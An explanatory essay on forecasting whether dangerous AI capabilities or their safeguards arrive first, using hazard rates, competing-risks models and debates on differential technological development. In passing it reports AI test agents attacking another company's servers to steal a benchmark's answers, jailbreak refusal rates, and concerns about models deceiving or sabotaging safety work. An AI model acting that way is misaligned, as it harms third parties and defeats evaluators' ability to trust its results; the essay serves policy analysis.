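# Modelling the order in which dangerous AI capabilities and safeguards arrive

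## Forecasting an order instead of a date

A forecast of order estimates which of two events will happen first. In AI safety, these are usually the arrival of a dangerous AI capability and the arrival of the safeguard meant to contain it. For example, an AI system might be able to give real help with a severe cyberattack by finding previously unknown flaws in well-defended computers and writing working code to exploit them. The safeguard might be a filter that blocks such requests, or a rule that forbids a company to release the system without one. Attackers gain little if the filter works before the system is released to the public, but if the release comes first, anyone with access can misuse the system until the filter works.

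Most AI forecasts predict dates rather than the order of events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models, which mostly try to predict the year in which machines will match people across a wide range of work. Such a date helps with some decisions, but it is less useful for deciding when to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, explains that a government that acts too soon may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public open to serious harm. Rules are too late if they arrive after the dangerous capability, so a date for the capability alone is not enough to decide when to act.

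### What counts as an arrival

To know which event came first, we have to be able to date each one. A milestone is an event defined precisely enough to date. "AI becomes dangerous" is not a milestone, because two people watching the same systems could date it years apart.

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system, defined by a stated test or threshold, that would allow severe harm if nothing contained it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes such definitions in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. One of its conditions for tracking a capability closely is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm. The framework sets two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing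 bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers much smaller harms than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a model could meet the first and remain far short of the second. The state's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). The law leaves large developers to set their own capability thresholds.

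The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years. Many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

Even a well-written threshold leaves some choice about the date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The ability presumably predates both announcements, since tests only reveal what training has already produced. A forecaster therefore has to decide beforehand whether the milestone is "the developer cannot rule it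 out" or "the developer confirms it", which were 25 days apart for Astra.

A safeguard is anything meant to contain a dangerous capability: an alignment technique (a way of getting a model to act as its developers intend), an evaluation, a deployment or security measure, or a law in force. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra included training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that flag suspicious use, monitoring for unauthorised actions, and a plan to open its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened these protections, then released the model on 3 September.

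When that safeguard arrived depends on the pass mark we choose. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This part of the safeguard therefore existed by September 2026 if the pass mark is 90%, but not if it is 99%.

Wording can make the order as hard to record as numbers can. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that the company had skipped safeguards its own framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that these safeguards were required only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range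 autonomy, the ability to operate alone over long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this autonomy, and it also called its own wording "ambiguous". The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of safeguards beside it calls for protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about whether the release lacked a required safeguard.

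A law's official starting date may not be the milestone a forecast needs. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what amounted to an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At an August hearing, according to the news site Mission Local, a state official acknowledged that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A legal commentary from LawAI similarly concluded that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident do not apply and that the fourth is doubtful. "SB 53 takes effect" and "California requires developers to report an attack like this one" are therefore different milestones, and on the official's reading only the first had happened.

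### Hazard, survival and median

Once both events have definitions, a forecaster can attach probabilities to their dates. Let $T$ be the time from today until an event happens. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta t \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta t}$$

The medical statistics paper *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) suggests picturing hazards as momentary forces that push a process out of its current state. If an event has a hazard of 0.3 a year and hasn't happened yet, it has about a 0.6% chance (0.3/52) of happening in the next week. A hazard is a rate, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. An event with a constant hazard of 12 a year happens after a month on average.

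The survival probability, $S(t)$, is the chance that the event has still not happened by time $t$. (The name comes from medicine, where the event is often death.) To get it from a constant hazard $h$, cut the time $t$ into $n$ short steps. The event fails to happen in each step with probability of about $1 - ht/n$, and it has to fail in all of them, which gives $(1 - ht/n)^n$. As the steps shrink, this approaches $e^{-ht}$. If the hazard changes over time, the total hazard up to $t$ takes the place of $ht$:

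$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

With a hazard of 0.3 per year, the chance that the event happens within a year is $1 - e^{-0.3}$, or 26%. This is a little under 30% because the hazard applies only until the event happens.

The median is the time $m$ by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, so that $S(m) = 1/2$. For a constant hazard this works out at

$$m = \frac{\ln 2}{h} \approx \frac{0.693}{h}$$

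A constant hazard is a strong assumption, though it keeps the arithmetic short. It implies that after three years of waiting, the expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start, which is a poor description of research that builds on itself.

### From two hazards to an order

In an invented example, the cyberattack capability has a constant hazard of 0.3 a year and its safeguard has a constant hazard of 0.2. The median arrival times are 0.693/0.3 = 2.3 years for the capability and 0.693/0.2 = 3.5 years for the safeguard. The capability is more likely to come first, but the safeguard comes first with probability 0.40, which the medians alone don't show.

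To see why, consider the ways in which the safeguard can win. It has to arrive at some moment $t$, and the capability must still be absent at that moment. The probability density of the safeguard's arrival at $t$ is its hazard times its survival probability, $0.2e^{-0.2t}$. The chance that the capability has not yet arrived is $e^{-0.3t}$. If the two arrivals are independent, these multiply, and adding up over every possible moment gives

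$$P(\text{safeguard first}) = \int_0^\infty 0.2\,e^{-0.2t}\,e^{-0.3t}\,dt = \frac{0.2}{0.3 + 0.2} = 0.40$$

The first lemma of *A secretary for Messrs. Luce and Mallows* (2026), a mathematics paper, is the same integral with letters for the two hazards.

The same result follows without the integral. In any short interval before either event has happened, the capability has a chance of arriving proportional to 0.3 and the safeguard a chance proportional to 0.2, so the first to arrive is the safeguard two times in five. *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo* (2016) calls this set-up an exponential race, in which the first arrival has a hazard equal to the sum of the separate hazards, and each event's chance of coming first is proportional to its own hazard. In the example, the first arrival has a hazard of 0.5 and so a median of 1.4 years. Which event comes first does not depend on when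 it comes, so a first arrival next month has the same 40% chance of being the safeguard as a first arrival in year six.

In the cases where the safeguard arrives first, its median arrival time is 1.4 years, compared with 3.5 years across all cases, because the capability has usually arrived before 3.5 years have passed. The third lemma in *A secretary for Messrs. Luce and Mallows* proves the general version. Someone planning for the safeguard to arrive first should therefore picture it arriving early, and should not expect the capability to arrive later than a safeguard that takes 3.5 years.

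None of this needs constant hazards. For any two independent arrivals $A$ and $B$, where $f_A$ is the probability density of $A$'s date and $S_B$ is the survival probability of $B$,

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \int_0^\infty f_A(t)\,S_B(t)\,dt$$

Engineers use the mirror image of this formula to calculate the probability that a component's strength will exceed the stress on it. *Shiha Distribution* (2026), a paper on reliability statistics, multiplies the density of the strength at each value by the probability that the stress falls below that value. When arrival dates replace strength and stress, the formula multiplies the density of the capability's arrival at each date by the probability that the safeguard is already there. With the hazards above, the result is again 0.40.

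The general formula depends on the whole spread of both dates, and medians leave most of that out. If each date were uncertain by only a few weeks around 2.3 and 3.5 years, the safeguard would almost never come first. The event with the later median can even be more likely to come first. Suppose the capability either comes with the next generation of models in two years (51%) or hits an obstacle and takes ten (49%). The safeguard either needs only an existing method and takes one year (49%), or needs new research and takes three (51%). The medians are two years for the capability and three for the safeguard. Yet the safeguard comes first whenever it takes one year, and also when it takes three and the capability takes ten, so its chance of coming first is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.49, or 74%.

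### Four views of the order

All these calculations assume that each event has a date, that someone can supply the probabilities, and that neither arrival affects the other. People who think about AI risk disagree about whether any of these assumptions hold. Some think people can choose the order, because a developer or a government can hold a capability back until its safeguard is ready. On this view, a forecast that treats both dates as given leaves out the most important decision. Others think analysts can compute the order from hazard rates, using competing-risks and multi-state models that let the rates change over time and as events occur. Others think that safety builds up gradually alongside capability, much as refusal rates rose from one OpenAI model to the next, and that no single order exists. The most sceptical view is that safeguards have no arrival date, in which case the formula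 would lack one of its two inputs.

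## The view that the order can be chosen

A developer chooses the order for a single model when it keeps the model private until its filters work, as OpenAI partly did with Astra. Choosing the order for a whole technology is harder, because no single organisation decides when the technology arrives.

Trying to choose the order in which technologies arrive is usually called differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for efforts to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. The practice is much older than the term. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and spread knowledge of defensive warfare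 in the hope of making aggression impractical. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in a working paper with almost the same title, cite low-emission technology as a modern precedent and propose changing the relative timing of other technologies to reduce risks beyond climate change.

### Which technology before which

Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and profitable, someone will probably build it, even if it is banned. For some technologies, a ban that mostly works is not enough, because a single release of something like self-replicating nanobots (microscopic machines) could end humanity. But he argued that people can influence how fast each technology develops, and potentially the order in which they arrive.

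For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could get offensive weapons, because a secret is very hard to keep once many people share it. This deadline comes after the weapon is invented. In the cyberattack example, the equivalent deadline is the public release of a capable model, which may come months after the developer finishes training it.

Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could speed up work on defences and so shorten the "period of vulnerability" between the first dangerous nanobots and adequate protection against them. That period is an exposure gap, the time during which a dangerous capability exists and its safeguard does not. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed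 was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds to computers, and some people might prefer that route to superintelligence.

This argument assumes that superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers. Nielsen (2024) replies in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that this is "not obvious at all", and that if superintelligence helps attackers more, it makes the situation worse.

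Bostrom kept the same order in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under the heading "Preferred order of arrival", he added that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate natural dangers such as asteroid impacts, and would reduce accidents with new technologies because it would make fewer mistakes than people. But he also saw reasons to want some things before superintelligence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, gives cognitive enhancement as an example, because it would help people work out how to control a superintelligence. Smarter people would also build AI faster, so enhancement helps only if it improves control more than capability. McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that it might, because developers could reach superintelligence by trial and error, while making it safe may take more foresight and mathematical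 ability.

Bostrom was less sure about brain emulation, the simulation of a particular human brain on a computer. An emulation might inherit human motives, and people would understand its abilities better than those of an AI. But research on emulation could instead produce AI that borrows parts of the brain's design without copying a whole person, and he considered that kind of AI unsafe. Even if emulation succeeded, people might face a second transition, from emulations to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, summarises his view that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of both is unclear. Advancing one technology can also advance a related, unwanted one, which limits how precisely anyone can choose an order.

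### State risk and step risk

How much the order matters depends on how the harm happens. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk, a distinction that appears to come from *Superintelligence*. State risk grows with the time spent in a condition. For example, humanity is more likely to suffer an asteroid strike by 2030 than by 2029 because it will have been exposed for a year longer. Step risk comes from moving to a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence.

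Suppose that a dangerous capability brings a pure step risk: if its safeguard is missing when it arrives, harm follows with probability $p$, and if the safeguard is there, no harm follows. The total probability of harm is then

$$P(\text{harm}) = p \times P(\text{capability first})$$

With the hazards used earlier, 0.3 a year for the capability and 0.2 for the safeguard, the capability comes first 60% of the time. If $p$ is 20%, the risk is 12%. The formula does not include the length of the exposure gap.

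For a pure state risk, let harm have a constant hazard $\lambda$ for as long as the capability exists without its safeguard. If that gap lasts for time $g$, the survival formula gives

$$P(\text{harm}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda g}$$

Here the order matters only because there is no gap if the safeguard comes first. The table compares the two kinds of risk, using invented values of 20% for $p$ and 0.1 a year for $\lambda$.

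| When the safeguard arrives | Step risk | State risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month before the capability | 0% | 0% |
| 1 month after | 20% | 0.8% |
| 22 months after | 20% | 16.8% |
| 24 months after | 20% | 18.1% |

Suppose that extra funding brings the safeguard forward by two months. If the safeguard was going to be a month late, the funding removes the whole 20% step risk but less than one percentage point of state risk. If it was going to be 24 months late, the funding leaves the step risk unchanged and lowers the state risk by a little over one percentage point. Extra funding therefore reduces a step risk only when the capability and the safeguard would arrive close together, but it reduces a state risk with every month of delay it removes.

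Criminal misuse of a released cyberattack model is mostly a state risk, because attackers get another chance each month. An AI system that would seize control as soon as it could is closer to a step risk, though a single capability can bring both kinds of risk.

### How much a small speed-up can do

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), apply Bostrom's strategy within AI. They want to speed up applications that reduce risk, such as forecasting tools, systems that verify treaties, and AI that does safety research. Their central claim is that a small speed-up can be enough, because it may mean a risk-reducing application arrives before the risk-generating one it is meant to counter. If AI takes over safety research early enough relative to capabilities research, they argue, safety techniques might keep up with more complex systems.

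The two-hazard example gives a rough idea of how often a small speed-up would change the order. Bringing the safeguard forward by $s$ years works only if the safeguard would otherwise have arrived less than $s$ years after the capability. Once the capability has arrived, the chance that the safeguard takes more than $s$ further years is $e^{-0.2s}$, so

$$P(\text{capability still first}) = 0.6\,e^{-0.2s}$$

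A three-month speed-up lowers this probability from 60% to 57%, so it changes the order in about 3 cases in 100. If research moved ten times faster, making both hazards ten times higher, the same three months would lower it from 60% to 36%. This supports Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's emphasis on periods of rapid progress, when capabilities can change greatly within a few months. At a slower pace, small speed-ups usually don't change the order.

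They do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, since companies soon build most of what is profitable. The gain may be only weeks or months for the most profitable applications, but it could be many months or even years for those that companies neglect.

Nielsen's account of when markets produce safety can help identify neglected applications. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because their own customers bore an obvious risk. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, is spread thinly or takes years to appear. A filter against cyberattacks mainly protects people other than the model's users, so companies may well invest too little in it.

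Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose several ways to speed up an application:

- **Data.** Safety researchers could save their working notes and intermediate results, so that developers can later train models to do the same work. They could also write tests that score a model's performance, since developers improve fastest on tasks they can grade automatically.
- **Scaffolding.** This is software built around a finished model to make it better at a particular task. The next model may make it obsolete, but the work is still worthwhile if it helps during a critical period.
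- **Computing power.** As AI does more of the research, decisions about where to spend computing power increasingly determine which field advances fastest. Advocates can persuade company leaders and governments to reserve some for safety.
- **Adoption.** Better interfaces and a trusted brand could bring an application into use as soon as the underlying models are good enough.

### Applications or paradigms, faster or slower

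Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) places this work within a wider strategy called differential AI development. People can pursue this strategy by speeding up safer applications or paradigms (the basic approaches to building AI), or by slowing down riskier ones.

One paradigm they consider safer is an agent made by adding scaffolding to a language model, because people can follow more of its work than that of an agent trained end to end. Changing the paradigm could have lasting effects, since later developers build on existing foundations. It would also be expensive, because a safer approach may have to compete with one that rich companies already favour. And the change could speed up AI as a whole more than a single application would.

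In the two-hazard model, delaying the capability by three months changes the order exactly as often as bringing the safeguard forward by three months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up safeguards for practical reasons. Anyone can start building a useful tool without permission. But if one company holds back a risky product, another may release one instead, so delay usually needs wide agreement. Proposals to pace all the leading developers together are attempts to secure that agreement.

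Nielsen is more hopeful than Bostrom about slowing technology down. He compares a technology ban to the locks on a house, which don't stop every burglar but are still worth having. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, even without a direct ban. He also cites ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to replicate its technology. A government that controls a bottleneck like this has some power over the order, at least until someone else builds the machines.

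### Side effects of speeding up

A safety project can also bring the dangerous capability forward. If it brings the safeguard forward by six months and the capability by four, the safeguard gains only two months on the capability. If it brings both forward equally, the order stays the same and there is less time to prepare.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the side effects depend on the application. Tools for automated negotiation are peripheral to AI progress. They might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from core AI work, so the net effect is probably very small. Methods for automated research, however, may spread from one field to others. For that application, they would compare the benefit of having it earlier with the benefit of the extra time that leaving it alone would give. They give no numbers, and the objection remains strongest against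 automated safety research, the application with the clearest role in their argument about order.

The advantage from speeding up a technology may also be temporary. Companies might have built the same thing a little later, or a new method might replace it, as deep learning replaced earlier translation systems. Proponents reply that a temporary advantage can still come at a crucial time. This is a good answer for a step risk, because the safeguard only has to be ready when the capability arrives.

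### Whether a solution will come anyway

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that there is no need to delay AI, because people will learn how to control a superintelligence as AI progresses. He distinguishes two kinds of unsolved problem. Even if nobody in 2016 could build a battery that took a car more than 600 kilometres on one charge, engineers would know roughly where a better one would come from. By contrast, existing technology offers no route to capturing a live Tyrannosaurus by time travel. Agar thinks controlling AI resembles the battery problem, so delaying AI would also delay the solution.

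His reason is that the first AI systems to act on their own will be clumsy. IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could not have planned a trip. If a clumsy system forms a harmful goal, Agar expects people to notice and reprogram it, and to have many chances to try again. He accepts that some risk remains but thinks the likely benefits, for example in treating cancer, justify it.

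Even if people can be expected to solve a problem eventually, they may not solve it in time. A delay in developing a better battery harms nobody, but a late safeguard leaves an exposure gap. McAleese gives a reason to expect safeguards to be late. A developer who wants to build a safe superintelligence has to work out both how to create it and how to align it, while a reckless rival only has to work out how to create it. Physicists similarly built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, long before anyone could generate electricity from controlled fusion.

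Agar's point about repeated attempts is stronger, because such attempts would replace one large step with many small ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 only partly fits this point. People discovered what OpenAI's agents had done and could learn from it, but hundreds of agents attacking another company's servers are no longer clumsy in Agar's sense.

The reconstruction of Bostrom's book includes another argument against delay, which is that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier begins with less advanced technology, so it takes longer and leaves more time to prepare. This was a reason to start early, but it is not a reason to hurry the final stages now that the effort is well under way.

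### What delay costs

Delaying superintelligence also prolongs the dangers that it might have reduced. To compare the two effects, McAleese starts from a guess that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each further year of alignment research might lower that chance by about one percentage point. Using estimates from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the total from state risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids at about 0.003% a year. That is roughly 1/300 of the reduction from a year of research.

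Other new technologies matter more. McAleese uses Ord's figures to put the risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. This is the best argument for developing superintelligence first, because a safe one could help people through the other transitions. But 8% spread evenly over the century is only about 0.08% a year, so delaying superintelligence by a year would still reduce the total risk. This result depends on the guess about alignment research. If a year of research reduced the risk from AI by less than about 0.08 percentage points, delay would increase the total risk.

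McAleese's preferred solution is to slow the other dangerous technologies as well, although this would take a great deal of international coordination. Superintelligence could then still arrive before them without alignment researchers losing any time.

The state risks could also be larger than Ord estimates. In the reading-group post, Kenzi Amodei points out that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations among some 10²² stars, so something must usually prevent civilisations from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is probably not a runaway AI, because a runaway AI would also spread visibly. Dangers that come before AI would then deserve more weight. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life.

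People who agree on every probability can still disagree about delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. When he posted the paper online, he noted that he had set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. The interests of people alive today can favour speed where minimising existential risk favours waiting, because delay uses up part of their lives.

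### Telling safeguards from dangers

Nielsen mainly doubts that anyone can reliably tell which technologies to speed up. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme thought that a missile shield, though it looks defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines can support an attack if the attacker vaccinates its own side and denies the vaccines to the other. Bostrom recommended superintelligence in 2002 as a way to reduce other risks, but Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today.

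AI safety research has the same problem. Nielsen, like many others, argues that some alignment work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. He recommends that independent evaluators from different backgrounds regularly reassess which work reduces risk, and suggests that prediction markets might help them.

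## The view that the order can be computed from hazards

A government with a limited budget might have to choose between funding a safeguard and delaying a capability. To choose well, it needs to know how much each option would change the order of arrival, and how much harm that change would prevent. On this view, analysts can work out both from hazards. They can borrow the methods from medicine, where researchers estimate, for example, how likely a dialysis patient is to receive a transplant before dying. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, trace such work back to Daniel Bernoulli's 18th-century study of how eradicating smallpox would change death rates.

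### Competing risks

A competing-risks model follows each case until the first of several possible events happens. In the cyberattack example, the case begins with neither the capability nor the safeguard and ends when one of them arrives.

Each event has a cause-specific hazard, which is the rate at which that event happens now, given that none of the events has happened yet. If $T$ is the time of the first event, whichever it is, the capability's cause-specific hazard is

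$$h_C(t) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta t \text{ and the capability is first} \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta t}$$

To estimate the safeguard's cause-specific hazard for 2029, a forecaster should assume that 2029 has begun and neither the capability nor the safeguard has arrived. This model leaves out how fast safety research would go once the capability existed.

The next step is to find the overall survival, the probability that neither event has happened by time $t$. Because either event would end the wait, the two hazards add up:

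$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \big(h_C(u) + h_S(u)\big)\,du\right)$$

With the hazards used earlier, 0.3 a year for the capability and 0.2 for the safeguard, this is $e^{-0.5t}$, which falls to 8% after five years.

The last step gives the cumulative incidence, the probability that a given event has occurred by a given date and was the first to occur. The calculation is the earlier one for the chance of coming first, except that it stops at time $t$ and writes the chance that neither event has happened as $S(u)$:

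$$I_C(t) = \int_0^t S(u)\,h_C(u)\,du$$

For constant hazards, Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the result in closed form:

$$I_C(t) = \frac{h_C}{h_C + h_S}\left(1 - e^{-(h_C + h_S)t}\right)$$

After five years, there is a 55% chance that the capability has come first, a 37% chance that the safeguard has, and an 8% chance that neither has arrived. As $t$ grows, the first two probabilities approach the 60% and 40% found earlier.

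Each cumulative incidence depends on every hazard in the model, because $S(u)$ contains them all. Kipourou, Charvat and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of the adjusted cause-specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models*, point out that this breaks the usual one-to-one link between an event's hazard and its probability. Koller and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary drug trial. Without treatment, patients have a hazard of 1 for death from the disease and 0.5 for death from anything else, so a third of them eventually die of something else. One drug halves the disease hazard and leaves the other unchanged. Half the patients then die of other causes, because more of them live long enough to do so. Another drug lowers the disease hazard by 40% and the other hazard by 20%, and the share who die of other causes still rises from a third to 40%.

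A general slowdown in AI could have a similar effect. If it cut the capability's hazard by 40% and the safeguard's by 20%, the hazards would fall to 0.18 and 0.16 a year, and the safeguard's eventual chance of coming first would rise from 40% to 47%. But the chance that the safeguard comes first within one year would fall from 16% to 14%, because both would tend to arrive later. The slowdown would raise the safeguard's chance of having come first only after about 3.7 years. The chance that the capability comes first within one year would drop much more, from 24% to 15%. An analyst who plotted only the safeguard's curve could therefore mistake a helpful policy for a harmful one. Allignol and colleagues found crossing curves of this kind in simulations based on a trial of diabetic patients on dialysis, and they recommend analysing every hazard in the model.

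### Treating the rival event as censoring

An analyst who studies each event separately might estimate when the safeguard will arrive by treating every case in which the capability came first as censored. Censoring means knowing only that an event had not happened when observation stopped. Using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, means assuming that the censored cases have the same prospects as those still under observation. This is reasonable for a patient who moves abroad, who can still fall ill later, but wrong for a patient who has died of something else and no longer can.

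*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives an example with five people who have each had a hip replacement. Three later need a second operation, and the other two die with their first implant still in place. So 60% of the patients need a second operation, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 100%, because the method treats the two who died as if they would eventually have needed one too.

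The error is just as visible in real data. Putter and colleagues followed 329 men with HIV to see which came first, AIDS or a form of the virus with a much worse prognosis. When they censored the rival event each time, the estimates after 13 years were 56.7% for AIDS and 49.6% for the new form, which add up to more than 100%. The correct cumulative incidences were 40.8% and 37.5%. Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012), in *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, found a larger error among 383 patients in Lille:

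| Outcome after five years | Rival events censored | Competing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Died on this form of dialysis | 50% | 30% |
| Moved to another form of dialysis | 59% | 32% |
| Received a transplant | 39% | 26% |
| None of these | 12% | 12% |
| Total | 160% | 100% |

The error grows as the rival event becomes more common. It is also widespread. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 clinical studies from leading journals, all in patients prone to competing risks, and found the error in 24.

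In the AI example, censoring the capability gives the safeguard a probability of $1 - e^{-0.2 \times 5}$, or 63%, of arriving within five years. Censoring the safeguard gives the capability 78%. These add up to 141%, so they can't both be probabilities of arriving first. The calculation uses the wrong survival term. For the safeguard, it uses $e^{-0.2u}$, the probability that the safeguard hasn't arrived by time $u$, instead of $e^{-0.5u}$, the probability that neither has arrived.

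The AI case differs from the medical ones in that a safeguard can still arrive after the capability, whereas a dead patient can't receive a transplant. The 63% is the probability that the safeguard exists after five years, whether it came before or after the capability, provided that the capability's arrival leaves the safeguard's hazard at 0.2. If the hazard instead rises to 0.5 once the capability exists, the probability is 79%. The probability that a safeguard exists by 2031 is much higher than the probability that one arrives by then and before the capability, so a forecast of one can't be used as a forecast of the other.

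### A recipe for simulating the order

Allignol and colleagues suggest thinking of a competing-risks model as a set of instructions for generating histories:

1. Draw the time of the first event, using the sum of the hazards.
2. Draw which event it was, with probabilities in proportion to the hazards at that time.

If the hazards are constant, the computer can find the time of the first event by picking a random number between 0 and 1, taking its natural logarithm, changing the sign and dividing by the total hazard of 0.5. If the number is 0.37, the first event happens after 2.0 years. The computer then picks a second random number and chooses the capability if that number is below 0.6. If it is 0.71, the safeguard comes first. In about 6,000 of 10,000 simulated histories, the capability will come first, and the share will usually be within one percentage point of the exact 60%.

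The formula is quicker when the hazards are constant, but simulation works better when they change. For example, a new generation of computer chips might double the capability's hazard to 0.6 after two years. The capability comes first in 60% of histories where the first arrival is before the change, and in 75% of those where it is after, because 0.6 is three quarters of the new combined hazard of 0.8. Overall, the capability comes first in 66% of histories.

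Many researchers instead draw a separate date for each event and keep the earlier one. If they draw the dates independently from the same hazards, they get the same results as with the two-step recipe. Allignol and colleagues object that this approach assumes dates nobody could observe, such as the day a patient who died of a stroke would have died of cancer. That objection is weaker for AI, where both events can happen and have real dates. But researchers who draw separate dates must also decide whether the dates are correlated, while the two-step recipe requires only the cause-specific hazards.

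### Estimating hazards from records

Medical researchers can estimate hazards from patients' records. The standard tool is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which the statisticians Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published in 1978. For each date on which a patient changes state, the researcher divides the number of patients who moved from one state to another by the number who were under observation in the first state just before. This fraction estimates the hazard at that moment.

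In the HIV study, the new form of the virus first appeared in one man after 0.112 years, when all 329 men were at risk, so the estimated hazard at that moment was 1/329, or 0.30%. The first AIDS diagnosis came after 1.44 years. By then 309 men were still at risk, and the estimated probability of having had neither event was 97.2%. The diagnosis therefore added 1/309 × 97.2%, or 0.31%, to the cumulative incidence of AIDS. Repeating this calculation for every event gives the whole curve.

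When patients can make more than two kinds of move, the researcher arranges the fractions for each date in a matrix, with a row for each starting state and a column for each ending state. The diagonal holds the fractions of patients who stay in the same state. Multiplying the matrices in date order gives the probability of getting from any state to any other.

The estimator requires many histories, and the reason observation stopped in each must be unrelated to what would have happened next. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025) describes the estimator for a sample of independent individuals, each with dated moves between states and a date on which observation stopped. One of its examples is a trial with 929 colon cancer patients.

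AI has only one history, so the estimator would have only one case to use. If the cyberattack capability arrived first, in 2026, the estimator would put its hazard at zero on every earlier date and give it a 100% chance of arriving on the day it did, which is useless for forecasting. A forecaster could instead treat each pair of a capability and its safeguard as a patient, and pairs for which neither has arrived would count as censored cases. But the pairs would have to be comparable, and they would hardly be independent if the same few companies were building all of them. Most hazards for AI will have to come from expert judgement, and the formulas work equally well with those.

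### Four states instead of a single race

A competing-risks model ends at the first arrival, but the length of the exposure gap depends on what happens afterwards. A multi-state model includes these later events by assigning a hazard to each possible move between states. The AI example needs four states: neither, capability only, safeguard only, and both. The world starts in "neither" and can move to "capability only" or "safeguard only", and from either of those to "both". The exposure gap is the time the world spends in "capability only".

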